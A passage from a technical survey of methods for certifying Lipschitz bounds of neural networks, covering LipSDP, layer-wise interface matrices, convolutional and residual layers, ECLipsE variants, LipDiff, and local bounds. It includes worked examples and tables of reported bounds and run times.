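The general supply rate used by Aquino and colleagues also contains a cross term between a layer's input and output, which might gain something over passing on only a matrix. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) starts from this form. Each layer satisfies an inequality with its own matrices Q_i, S_i and R_i, and a block tridiagonal coupling matrix combines these inequalities. The paper then sets the coupling matrix to zero to reduce the number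 of unknowns. This forces S_i = 0 and R_i = −Q_{i−1}, and leaves only the interface matrices X_i = −Q_i.

Their 2024 paper proves that this simplification does not worsen the bound for fully connected networks. Whenever some choice of Q_i, S_i and R_i certifies a bound, eliminating the layers one by one produces interface matrices that certify the same bound. As printed, the theorem reverses the signs of two terms, and no network could satisfy its conditions for a positive bound, but the proof holds with the signs from the earlier paper. The passivity indices are therefore weak because they are numbers where the chain requires matrices, and adding a cross term cannot fix that.

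An interface matrix also allows a layer to be replaced without solving the whole program again. In the diagonal example, X_1 = diag(¼, 4) certifies a bound of 1 for every output layer with W_2ᵀW_2 ⪯ X_1. The row W_2 = (0.3, 1.6) just meets this condition. The new network has a product bound of about 3.26, but its certified bound and true constant are both 1. The product bound allows similar replacements, but only if the new matrix has a small enough norm.

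### When the product bound is already the best

LipSDP never does worse than the product bound, and the forward recursion shows for which networks it does no better. Let

σ_i = ‖W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ‖

and choose the same multiplier λ_i = 2/σ_i for all neurons in layer i. Then

M_i = λ_iI − ¼λ_i² W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ ⪰ (2/σ_i − 1/σ_i) I = I/σ_i.

So M_i is positive definite, and the recursion can continue. (Xu and Sivaranjani, who prove that this choice is always feasible, print an equals sign where the inequality belongs. Equality holds only if the layer stretches all directions equally in the current weighted length.) It follows that M_i⁻¹ ⪯ σ_iI, and therefore σ_{i+1} ≤ σ_i‖W_{i+1}‖². Starting from σ_1 = ‖W_1‖², we get

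σ_N ≤ ‖W_1‖² · ‖W_2‖² · … · ‖W_N‖².

The certified bound for these multipliers, √σ_N, therefore lies between LipSDP's optimal bound and the product bound. In the diagonal example, λ_1 = ½ gives M_1 = diag(0.25, 0.484) and a bound of 2.87, already well below 4.

LipSDP's bound equals the product bound exactly when

‖W_N · … · W_2 · W_1‖ = ‖W_N‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

If this equation holds, no improvement is possible, because the norm on the left is a lower limit on any bound that covers all slopes between 0 and 1. For the converse, suppose LipSDP's bound equals the product bound. Then √σ_N lies between two equal numbers, so every step σ_{i+1} ≤ σ_i‖W_{i+1}‖² must be an equality. This requires W_{i+1} to stretch most in a direction for which M_i has its smallest eigenvalue, 1/σ_i. Because of how M_i depends on W_i, the output of W_i can also be longest in that direction. Following these directions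 from the output back to the input gives a single input difference that every matrix in turn stretches by its full norm.

Networks with one neuron per layer satisfy the equation, and so does ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where W_2W_1 = 2 = √2 · √2. Random weight matrices almost never satisfy it exactly, but the improvement can still be modest. Xu and Sivaranjani computed the bounds for random ReLU networks with 4 inputs and 1 output, drawing the weights from a normal distribution and rescaling each matrix to a norm between 0.4 and 1.8. The table shows the results for 20 neurons per hidden layer.

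| Layers | Product bound | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Neuron ÷ product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.020 | 0.938 | 0.856 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.173 | 0.985 | 0.819 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 3.430 | 2.607 | 1.978 | 0.58 |
| 75 | 1.091 | 0.565 | 0.287 | 0.26 |

The advantage grows with depth, but at 75 layers it amounts to less than 2% per layer. It also shrinks with width. At 20 layers, LipSDP-Neuron's bound is 62% of the product bound when each layer has 20 neurons and 80% when each has 100. Xu and Sivaranjani did not estimate the networks' true Lipschitz constants, so we can't tell from these figures how loose the bounds still are.

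They also report bounds from CPLip, the Combettes–Pesquet method, and describe them as the most accurate for smaller networks. The table gives 0.469 for the two-layer network, but the two-layer formula cannot give less than 0.510, half the product bound. The reported CPLip values are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's at every size where both are available, so a factor of 2 seems to be missing. After doubling the CPLip values, CPLip and LipSDP-Layer nearly agree on these networks, and LipSDP-Neuron is more accurate than either.

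### Convolutional, pooling and residual layers

The backward chain can combine different kinds of layers. It can include any layer for which some matrix condition guarantees that Δz_{k−1}ᵀX_{k−1}Δz_{k−1} is at least Δz_kᵀX_kΔz_k. Pauli and colleagues give such conditions for most layers of an image classifier, but several of these conditions restrict the interface matrices, and each restriction can loosen the bound.

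| Layer | Interface matrices allowed | What the certificate ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with activation | Any symmetric matrix | Nothing that LipSDP uses |
| Convolution | The same block at every position | Links between positions; the edges of the image |
| Average pooling | The same block at every position | Differences that cancel in the average |
| Maximum pooling | The same diagonal block at every position | Links between channels as well |
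| GroupSort activation | A multiple of the identity plus a multiple of the all-ones matrix in each group | Links between groups; most directions within a group |
| Residual block, fully connected | Any symmetric matrix before and after the block | Nothing that LipSDP uses |

A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image or signal. Instead of writing out the full weight matrix, Pauli and colleagues treat the convolution as a dynamical system that moves along the signal. For a one-dimensional convolution spanning three positions, the state x(t) stores the two previous inputs, and

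x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t).

The certificate then uses two matrices as storage functions. X_k measures differences from layer to layer, and P measures differences in the state from one position to the next. At each position, the new state measured by P plus the output measured by X_k must not exceed the old state measured by P plus the input measured by X_{k−1}. Summing over all positions cancels the intermediate P terms and leaves the condition on X_{k−1} and X_k.

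For example, the filter y(t) = ½u(t) + ½u(t−1) averages neighbouring values of a signal with one channel. With X_{k−1} = X_k = 1 and P = ½, the two sides of the condition differ by ¼(x − u)², which is never negative, so the filter has Lipschitz bound 1. This is the smallest bound that holds for signals of every length, but the filter's constant is only 0.707 on a signal with one value and 0.9985 on a signal with 28. Pauli and colleagues list this cut-off error as one source of looseness. Images need one state for each of the two directions and a P that doesn't link them, which can loosen the bound further.

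Restricting the interface matrix to one repeated block keeps the program small. A layer with 8 channels on a 14 × 14 image has 1,568 values, so a free interface matrix would have about 1.2 million unknowns, while the repeated 8 × 8 block has 36. The first fully connected layer after the convolutions must also use this block, even though its weights usually link different positions.

Average pooling replaces a group of neighbouring values by their mean. For four values, its Lipschitz constant is ½. Because averaging is linear, it can be exchanged with any linear mixing of the channels, so the condition X_{k−1} = ¼X_k works for every symmetric block. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each group and is not linear. The certificate uses only the fact that pooling does not increase the norm of the difference in each channel. These inequalities can be weighted and added, but they don't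 constrain the product of differences in two channels, so the block has to be diagonal. As the absolute-value example showed, a diagonal matrix can lose all of a free matrix's improvement over the product bound.

GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups of neurons, needs a different restriction. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors of neuron values, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. For each group, the interface matrix can therefore combine the squared length of the difference between the two vectors with the square of the sum of that difference's entries, but it cannot treat individual neurons differently.

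Residual blocks benefit from the joint treatment. A block of the form

y = φ(u + W_2φ(W_1u + b))

gets a matrix condition with three block rows:

- (X_{k−1}, −W_1ᵀΛ_1, −Λ_2)
- (−Λ_1W_1, 2Λ_1, −W_2ᵀΛ_2)
- (−Λ_2, −Λ_2W_2, 2Λ_2 − X_k).

The two corner blocks −Λ_2 represent the connection that carries u past the inner layers. With one neuron, W_1 = 1, W_2 = −1 and b = 0, the rule of adding 1 to the correction's constant gives a bound of 2. Setting Λ_1 = Λ_2 = X_{k−1} = X_k = 1 turns the matrix condition into

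(Δu − Δv − Δy)² + Δv² ≥ 0,

where v is the output of the inner neuron, so the block has Lipschitz bound 1. For twenty such blocks in a row, the chain of matrix conditions still gives 1 instead of about a million.

### How much the restrictions cost in practice

Pauli and colleagues tested the equivalence numerically on two 16-layer convolutional networks. They grouped the layers so that the program had 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 matrix inequalities, and got the same bound each time. The restriction on convolutions, however, loosened the bound. On the one network small enough for LipSDP, with two layers and 8 channels, LipSDP gave a tighter bound from the full weight matrices. In Pauli and colleagues' earlier experiments on one-dimensional signals, both versions of LipSDP gave better bounds for short signals, but their own method gave better bounds than LipSDP-Layer once the signal had more than 15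 values.

They also compared Lipschitz bounds for complete classifiers. The table gives the bounds from the joint program and from the same program cut into parts whose bounds are multiplied. A cut amounts to forcing the interface matrix at that point to be a multiple of the identity. The next column gives the bounds from LipSDP, also cut into parts. LipSDP treats convolutions as full matrices but needs a cut at every pooling layer and residual block.

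| Network | Joint program | Same program, cut | LipSDP, cut | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 201.5 | 237.8 | 292.4 | 423.7 |
| 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, MNIST | 7.04 | 10.46 | 9.63 | 16.06 |
| 18-layer fully connected residual network, MNIST | 7,265 | 59,040 | 127,800 | 443,500 |
| 18-layer convolutional residual network, MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁸ |
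| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 3,183 | 3,501 | 3,135 | 4,876 |

A single cut between the convolutional and fully connected layers of LeNet-5 raises its bound on MNIST by 18%. In the fully connected residual network, cuts around all eight residual blocks raise the bound eightfold. Despite the cuts, LipSDP's bound is lower than the joint program's on two networks that use maximum pooling. It is less than a third as large on the convolutional residual network and slightly lower on LeNet-5 for CIFAR-10. Pauli and colleagues attribute these results to the joint program's looser description of convolutions and, for LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, also to maximum pooling. For these two networks, the restrictions on the interface matrices loosen the bound more than the joint choice tightens it.

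## Computational cost and faster approximations

LipSDP is slow even after the split into small matrix inequalities, because the solver chooses all the unknowns jointly. In published tests on ordinary laptops, it takes several minutes for a fully connected network with about 2,000 hidden neurons. Faster methods fix the multipliers one layer at a time, cut the network into blocks, or replace the solver.

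### What an interior-point solver does

Standard semidefinite solvers such as MOSEK use interior-point methods. These keep the matrix Q in the inequality positive definite by adding a barrier, a term that grows without limit as Q approaches the edge of the allowed set. For LipSDP, the function to minimise becomes

ρ − t · log det Q,

where t > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. The solver minimises this function for a large t, then reduces t and continues from the point it has reached.

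For the network 3 · ReLU(2x), Q has rows (ρ, −2λ) and (−2λ, 2λ − 9). The minimum is at ρ = 48.6 and λ = 12.1 for t = 10, at ρ = 37.0 and λ = 9.26 for t = 1, and at ρ = 36.1 and λ = 9.03 for t = 0.1. As t decreases, the minimum approaches the solution, ρ = 36 and λ = 9. These three points already prove Lipschitz bounds of 6.97, 6.09 and 6.01, respectively.

The solver follows this path in Newton steps, each of which approximates the function by a quadratic and moves to its minimum. Suppose Q has r rows and there are q unknowns. A step needs the inverse of Q, which takes about r³ operations, and a q × q table of second derivatives, each of which takes up to r² operations. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore put the operation count at O(r³ + r²q²). For n hidden layers of m neurons, LipSDP-Neuron has about nm rows and nm unknowns, which gives O(n⁴m⁴). The number of Newton steps multiplies this count,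 but that number grows slowly and usually stays at a few dozen.

Memory grows with r² and q². For 49 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the table of second derivatives has 2.4 billion entries and takes about 19 GB in double precision, more than the 16 GB available on the laptop Xu and Sivaranjani used.

This growth is polynomial, although some descriptions call it exponential. According to the formula, doubling the depth multiplies the computation by 16, whether the network has 10 layers or 1,000. Under exponential growth, each additional layer would multiply the computation by a fixed factor. Polynomial growth can still be too fast in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* that these programs have polynomial-time guarantees, but that standard solvers are too slow and use too much memory to handle modern architectures.

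Measured times grow more slowly than the formula predicts. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 100 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 89 seconds for 10 layers and 789 seconds for 20, nearly nine times as long. If time grew with the fourth power of the number of hidden neurons, it would have taken 20 times as long. One likely reason for the slower growth is that each multiplier appears in only a few entries of the matrix, so a solver can skip many of the calculations.

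In the same tests, the running time of CPLip, the Combettes–Pesquet method, does grow exponentially with depth. With 40 neurons per layer, it took 0.4 seconds for 10 layers and 615 seconds for 20. The time grew by a factor of about 1,600, a little more than the 2¹⁰-fold increase in the number of terms in the method's sum, so the code evidently adds the terms one by one. The recursion that Combettes and Pesquet give needs only 210 matrix norms for 20 layers, so CPLip fails on deeper networks in these tests because of its implementation.

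### ECLipsE: one small program per layer

Xu and Sivaranjani's algorithm ECLipsE replaces the joint choice by a sequence of small ones. It follows the forward recursion for the interface matrices,

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i Γ_i Λ_i, with Γ_i = W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ,

and fixes the multipliers Λ_i before moving on to the next layer. To choose them, it looks one weight matrix ahead and solves

maximise c subject to M_i ⪰ c W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1}.

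At the solution, 1/√c is a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network that ends with W_{i+1}. ECLipsE therefore finds the best bound for this shortened network, given the multipliers it has already fixed, and does not use any later layers.

M_i is quadratic in Λ_i, so the constraint is not a linear matrix inequality. A standard transformation, the Schur complement, turns it into one with about 2m rows and m + 1 unknowns. Solving each of these programs takes O(m⁴) time, and the whole network takes O(nm⁴). The time now grows linearly with depth instead of with its fourth power, but it still grows with the fourth power of width.

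At the last hidden layer, the next weight matrix belongs to the output layer, so ECLipsE minimises the bound for the complete network. With only one hidden layer, it is therefore identical to LipSDP-Neuron. In the example with W_1 = diag(2, 0.5) and W_2 = diag(0.5, 2), it finds the exact Lipschitz constant, 1.

With more layers, accounting for only the next layer may not be enough. Let W_1 be the identity, W_2 = diag(2, 1) and W_3 = diag(1, 2). The network's Lipschitz constant is 2, and LipSDP-Neuron finds it. At the first hidden layer, c cannot exceed ¼, because the first entry of M_1 must be at least 4c and at most 1. When c = ¼, the second entry can be anything from ¼ to 1. A value of 1 leads to a final bound of 2, while ¼ leads to 4, the same as the product bound. Both values are optimal for the small program because it does not include W_3, which doubles the second direction. An interior-point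 solver normally stops well inside the allowed range, where the final bound is close to 2, but the program does not guarantee this.

Xu and Sivaranjani describe the loss from choosing in sequence as minor, and their results on random networks support this. In every case where LipSDP-Neuron finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher.

### ECLipsE-Fast: a formula instead of a program

ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the multiplier from the earlier comparison of LipSDP with the product bound:

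λ_i = 2/‖Γ_i‖.

The computation now uses only matrix products, inverses and norms, with no semidefinite program to solve, so the running time falls to O(nm³). Xu and Sivaranjani call this the fastest possible for methods that treat each layer's weights as a whole. The product bound still takes less computation, since one step of power iteration needs only about m² operations per layer.

The formula minimises ‖M_i⁻¹‖, which limits the length of the hidden difference after layer i in its longest direction. It doesn't account for how the next weight matrix, W_{i+1}, changes that length. In the diagonal example, the formula gives λ_1 = ½, so the hidden difference can reach length 2 in the first direction and 1.44 in the second. W_2 halves the first and doubles the second, so the bound is 2.87. The best shared multiplier, 16/17, allows a length of 4.25 in the first direction but only 1.06 in the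 second, and W_2 turns both into 2.125. ECLipsE-Fast's bound is 35% higher because its multiplier doesn't depend on W_2. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which extends both algorithms to limited regions of inputs, adds an intermediate version with one multiplier per layer that depends on the next weight matrix.

Neither algorithm has to hold the whole network in one matrix. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth and that the run time of ECLipsE-Fast barely depends on depth in practice. The run time does grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but it is so short that the growth hardly matters.

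### Bounds and run times on deep networks

Xu and Sivaranjani timed the methods on their random networks, using a laptop with a 12-core processor. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound, with the run time in brackets, for 80 neurons per hidden layer and a 15-minute time limit.

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
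| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.861 (393 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
| 50 | – | 0.670 (82 s) | over 15 min | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 75 | – | 0.627 (120 s) | – | 0.796 (0.13 s) |
| 100 | – | 0.557 (157 s) | – | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

ECLipsE-Fast's bound is within 1% of LipSDP-Layer's on all the random networks where both finished, far closer than in the diagonal example. At 30 layers, ECLipsE-Fast is about 7,000 times faster. ECLipsE is only 11 times faster than LipSDP-Neuron at 20 layers, although their complexity formulas differ by a factor of n³, which is nearly 7,000 for 19 hidden layers.

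Having one multiplier per neuron affects the bound more than choosing the multipliers jointly. At 50 layers, ECLipsE gives a certified radius 49% larger than the product bound does and takes 82 seconds, while ECLipsE-Fast gives one 21% larger and takes a tenth of a second.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP, because Xu and Sivaranjani ran it with a single large matrix. They left out Chordal-LipSDP, the method of Xue and colleagues, because only one of its settings is valid. That setting would still have been the natural one to compare against, since it gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron using smaller matrices. The times for the smallest networks are a poor measure of the algorithms' speed. LipSDP-Neuron took 5.7 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and most of that was probably start-up time.

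The methods' bounds differ less on shallow networks. Xu and Sivaranjani trained three-layer networks with 100 to 400 neurons per hidden layer to at least 97% accuracy on MNIST. LipSDP and both versions of ECLipsE gave very similar bounds, and they recommend ECLipsE-Fast for such networks because of its speed.

### Width, and cutting the network into blocks

A second way to save time, proposed by Fazlyab and colleagues, is to solve LipSDP for short blocks of layers and multiply the resulting bounds. This method chooses the multipliers jointly within each block but passes only one number between blocks, whereas ECLipsE passes a matrix at every layer but chooses the multipliers in sequence. Comparing the two methods shows which approximation loosens the bound less.

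Xu and Sivaranjani compared these methods on random networks with 100 layers of 80 to 160 neurons, which they split into blocks of 3, 5 or 10 layers for LipSDP. According to their plot, ECLipsE gave tighter bounds than LipSDP at every block size and took less time for comparable accuracy. ECLipsE-Fast also gave tighter bounds than LipSDP-Layer in less time at every block size. On these networks, then, passing a full matrix between all layers helps more than optimizing jointly within blocks.

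They give exact figures for wider 50-layer networks, with LipSDP split into blocks of five and a 30-minute time limit. The bounds are again fractions of the product bound.

| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron, in blocks | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.744 (388 s) | 0.758 (451 s) | 0.868 (0.4 s) | 0.873 (93 s) |
| 200 | 0.773 (1,387 s) | 0.785 (1,378 s) | 0.884 (0.6 s) | 0.888 (210 s) |
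| 300 | over 30 min | over 30 min | 0.897 (1.3 s) | 0.899 (612 s) |
| 400 | – | – | 0.900 (2.7 s) | over 30 min |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.912 (15.63 s) | – |

Cutting the network into blocks loosens the bound only slightly here. At 150 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron applied in blocks lowers the product bound by 24%, compared with 26% for ECLipsE. Random weights may be a favourable case, because the directions that two distant layers stretch are unrelated. In the trained 18-layer residual network of Pauli and colleagues, cuts around the residual blocks raised the bound eightfold.

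*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* points out that cutting a network into blocks helps only with depth, because a block of wide layers is still a large program. ECLipsE also scales poorly with width. Its run time grows by a factor of 3.6 from 150 to 200 neurons per layer, slightly more than the fourth power of the width predicts. With fourth-power growth, 300 neurons per layer would take about two hours and 1,000 about ten days.

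ECLipsE-Fast handles 1,000 neurons per layer in 15.63 seconds, but at that width it improves on the product bound by only 9%. As with LipSDP-Neuron, the improvement shrinks as the layers get wider, so at least for random weights, ECLipsE-Fast helps least on the wide networks that only it can handle.

### Replacing the solver

Wang, Hu and colleagues keep the joint choice but make it with a different algorithm. Their method, LipDiff, turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue optimisation problem that can be solved with first-order methods, the family of algorithms used to train neural networks. These methods use only gradients, so they avoid the q × q table of second derivatives that takes up so much memory in an interior-point solver.

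A short calculation shows how an eigenvalue can replace the matrix inequality. Take any ρ and any nonnegative multipliers, and suppose the smallest eigenvalue of LipSDP's matrix Q is −μ, with μ > 0, so that the inequality fails. For the stacked vector u of all the differences Δz_0, …, Δz_{N−1} that a real pair of inputs produces, we still have

ρ|Δx|² − |Δy|² ≥ uᵀQu ≥ −μ|u|².

The spectral norms of the weight matrices limit every hidden difference, so |u|² ≤ R²|Δx|² for a known number R². It follows that √(ρ + μR²) is a valid Lipschitz bound. The constraint has become a penalty, and the new task is to minimise

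ρ + R² · max(0, −λ_min(Q)),

where λ_min(Q) is the smallest eigenvalue. Every choice of nonnegative multipliers now gives some valid bound. The gradient of an eigenvalue depends only on its eigenvector, and iterative methods can approximate both by repeatedly multiplying a vector by Q. As with power iteration, stopping early can underestimate the violation μ, so a strict certificate needs an accurate eigenvalue at the end.

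With a large enough penalty, such a reformulation has the same optimal value as the original program. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* confirms this for a version called EP-LipSDP, which needs much less memory than an interior-point solver.

How close the first-order method gets to the optimal bound depends on how well the optimisation converges. In a sample run published with Wang and colleagues' code, the network had 97.89% accuracy on MNIST and 203,530 parameters, which matches a single hidden layer of 256 neurons. An ordinary solver for LipSDP gave a bound of 4.82 in 47 seconds. The first-order method, running on a graphics processor, gave a bound 3% higher, 4.98, in 9.8 seconds, which was almost five times faster.

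Xu and Sivaranjani got very different results on deep random networks, even though they ran LipDiff on two 80 GB A100 GPUs. With 80 neurons per layer, LipDiff's bound was 1.7 times the product bound at 20 layers, 156 times at 30, 5.3 times at 50 and 19 times at 75. At 100 layers, LipDiff exceeded the 15-minute limit. For 50 layers of 40 neurons, its bound was 2.6 million times the product bound. All these LipDiff bounds are useless because the product bound is tighter and takes almost no computation.

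The optimal value of the program never exceeds the product bound, so these runs must have stopped far from the optimum, as the erratic pattern also suggests. In the penalty formula above, R² includes products of squared spectral norms over many layers. It can be very large in a deep network, and then even a tiny remaining violation μ produces an enormous bound. This effect is weak in the sample run, which had one hidden layer. The two sets of results are compatible, but they don't show whether better settings would make LipDiff accurate on deep networks.

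### Improved formulas

Syed and Hu's *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the idea behind ECLipsE-Fast. Its starting point is that any diagonal Λ_i with M_i ≻ 0 allows the recursion to continue and leads to a valid bound. For positive multipliers, this condition is equivalent to

Λ_i⁻¹ ≻ ¼ Γ_i.

Each layer therefore requires finding a diagonal matrix larger than a known matrix. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* proposes four formulas for doing so.

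ECLipsE-SN uses λ_i = 2c/‖Γ_i‖, where c can be any number between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1. In the diagonal example, c = 32/17 gives the best shared multiplier and lowers the bound from 2.87 to 2.125.

ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, 2c divided by the sum of the absolute values in its row of Γ_i. The method relies on Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In the diagonal example, each row of Γ_1 has only one nonzero entry, so with c = 1 the multipliers are ½ and 8. These are the same as LipSDP-Neuron's, and the bound is exact.

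ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns of Γ_i before summing the entries. ECLipsE-Shift sets aside the diagonal of Γ_i, bounds the rest by its spectral norm, and adds the diagonal back. It fails on the diagonal example because removing the diagonal leaves a zero matrix, and the formula then makes M_1 zero.

The table compares the bounds on three-layer MNIST networks from Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments and on random networks with 100 neurons per layer.

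| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 200 neurons per layer | 19.66 | 19.29 | 20.58 | 19.28 | 19.04 |
| MNIST, 400 neurons per layer | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 50 layers | 39.53 | 39.53 | 37.43 | 44.50 | 39.48 |
| Random, 100 layers | 74.57 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 |

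No formula gives the lowest bound on every network. ECLipsE-Shift gives the lowest bounds on the MNIST networks and ECLipsE-GC on the random ones, although ECLipsE-GC is worse than ECLipsE-Fast on the wider MNIST networks. The best c varies too. Raising it from 1 to 1.3 lowers ECLipsE-SN's bound on the MNIST networks but increases it on the random ones. Syed and Hu recommend trying several values of c with each formula and keeping the smallest result. Every result is a valid bound, so the smallest one is too, and each attempt takes about as much computation as one run of ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS are even faster because they add up entries instead of computing a spectral norm.

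The MNIST figures also show how much the bounds from ECLipsE-Fast and LipSDP-Neuron can differ, although Xu and Sivaranjani reported them to be similar. For the network with 100 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast's bound is 8% higher than ECLipsE-Shift's. LipSDP-Neuron's bound cannot be higher than ECLipsE-Shift's, so ECLipsE-Fast's bound is at least 8% higher than LipSDP-Neuron's.

For the random networks, the ECLipsE-Fast values match those of Xu and Sivaranjani at every depth, so the networks are almost certainly the same. ECLipsE's bound for the 100-layer network is 57.73. ECLipsE-GC therefore closes about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE without solving a semidefinite program.

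### Convolutional networks and the largest networks

Exploiting the repeated structure of convolutions reduces computation further, and the joint choice can remain feasible here. Pauli and colleagues tested their layer-by-layer program on convolutional networks with images of 14 × 14 pixels at every layer. LipSDP took more than 5,000 times as long as their program on the smallest network, which had two layers and 8 channels, and ran out of memory on their laptop for all the others. For the 16-layer networks, solving many small matrix inequalities took less time than solving one large one that gives the same bound.

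The next table gives the run times in seconds for the classifiers whose bounds were compared earlier, along with two larger networks.

| Network | Joint program | Same program, cut | LipSDP, cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 126 | 117 | 17 |
| 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, MNIST | 909 | 329 | 7,344 |
| 18-layer fully connected residual network, MNIST | 59 | 4 | 1 |
| 18-layer convolutional residual network, MNIST | 98 | 36 | 77,471 |
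| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 152 | 97 | 22 |
| 4 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, MNIST | out of memory | 2,659 | 638 |
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | out of memory | 8,729 | – |

For the fully connected residual network, the joint program's bound is eight times smaller but takes 55 seconds longer to compute. For the convolutional residual network, LipSDP's bound is less than a third of the joint program's, but it takes 21.5 hours to compute instead of 98 seconds.

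The joint program runs out of memory on the last two networks, which have fully connected layers of 512 neurons. On the MNIST network, splitting the program into parts gives a bound of 556,400, compared with 13.2 million for LipSDP in parts and 16.2 million for the product bound. On the CIFAR-10 network, it gives 12.1 million, 28% less than the product bound. Even the bound of 556,400 is far too large for a useful certificate. If the top two scores differ by 1.4, the certified radius is about 0.000002.

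Reducing the number of unknowns does not always loosen the bound. In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) derived a program with three families of multipliers for networks with GroupSort activations. They set two of the families to zero to save time and got the same bounds in their tests.

The largest network to have received a bound of this kind depends on what one counts. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the largest network that LipSDP-Layer solved as a single program had 2,900 hidden neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues reached 3,000 with one hidden layer. ECLipsE-Fast covered 49,000 hidden neurons and about 48 million weights, but it optimised nothing jointly. Pauli and colleagues' joint program handled a convolutional network with 16 layers, 32 channels and about 100,000 hidden values, because one small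 block describes all the positions in a layer.

LipDiff has been applied to the largest classification task. Wang and colleagues report semidefinite bounds for large networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Given how LipDiff performed on deep random networks, these bounds need to be compared with the product bound to establish whether they are an improvement.

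## Bounds for a neighbourhood of one input

The Lipschitz bounds so far hold for every pair of inputs, but certifying one image requires a bound only for inputs close to it. The local Lipschitz constant over a ball around an input is the largest norm of the network's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) inside the ball. Luo and colleagues state this formula with generalised gradients, which also cover functions with kinks. The local constant never exceeds the global one and can be far smaller.

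### Neurons that cannot switch

Suppose the value entering a ReLU neuron is 3 for the original image, and no allowed perturbation changes it by more than 1. The value then stays between 2 and 4, where ReLU returns its input unchanged, so the interval of possible slopes shrinks from [0, 1] to exactly 1. If the value were −3, the slope would be exactly 0. Only neurons whose input range contains zero keep the full interval.

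For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), LipSDP gives a global bound of 2. In the ball of radius 1 around x = 3, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the local bound is 1. A local bound can also be smaller than the exact global Lipschitz constant. For example, the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 2 between −1 and 1, but slope 1 everywhere in the same ball.

### How the slopes tighten from layer to layer

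Narrowing a neuron's slopes requires a guaranteed range for the value that enters it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* gets this range from the interface matrix M_{i−1}, which the forward recursion has already computed. If w is the neuron's row of W_i, then

ℓ = √(w M_{i−1}⁻¹ wᵀ)

is a Lipschitz bound for the value entering the neuron. Within a ball of radius r, that value can differ from its value at the centre by at most rℓ. In the first layer M_0 = I, so ℓ is simply the length of w and doesn't depend on any slopes.

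The algorithm computes these ranges for a whole layer, takes the smallest and largest derivative of the activation function on each range, and then chooses the layer's multipliers. Let A_i and B_i be the diagonal matrices of lower and upper slopes. The recursion becomes

X_{i−1} = M_{i−1} + W_iᵀ A_i Λ_i B_i W_i

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i (A_i + B_i) W_i X_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ (A_i + B_i) Λ_i.

With A_i = 0 and B_i = I, this recursion reduces to the global one. Each layer now passes on a matrix and, through the ranges, information about the region around the input.

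A neuron with a fixed slope needs a very large multiplier λ for a tight bound. For one neuron with slope 1 and incoming and outgoing weights of 1, the recursion gives the bound √(1 + 1/λ), which approaches the true value 1 only as λ grows. Extreme multipliers cause rounding problems, so the implementation gives fixed-slope neurons 100 times the average multiplier of the others. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is affine, and the algorithm merges it exactly into the next one.

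Of the three variants, Acc is the most accurate. It solves a small semidefinite program with one multiplier per neuron. Fast also solves a program, but with one multiplier per layer. The closed-form variant, CF, needs no solver, but its formula requires the product of each neuron's lower and upper slopes to be zero. CF therefore widens the slope of a neuron that is always on from exactly 1 back to [0, 1], and benefits only from ReLU neurons that are always off.

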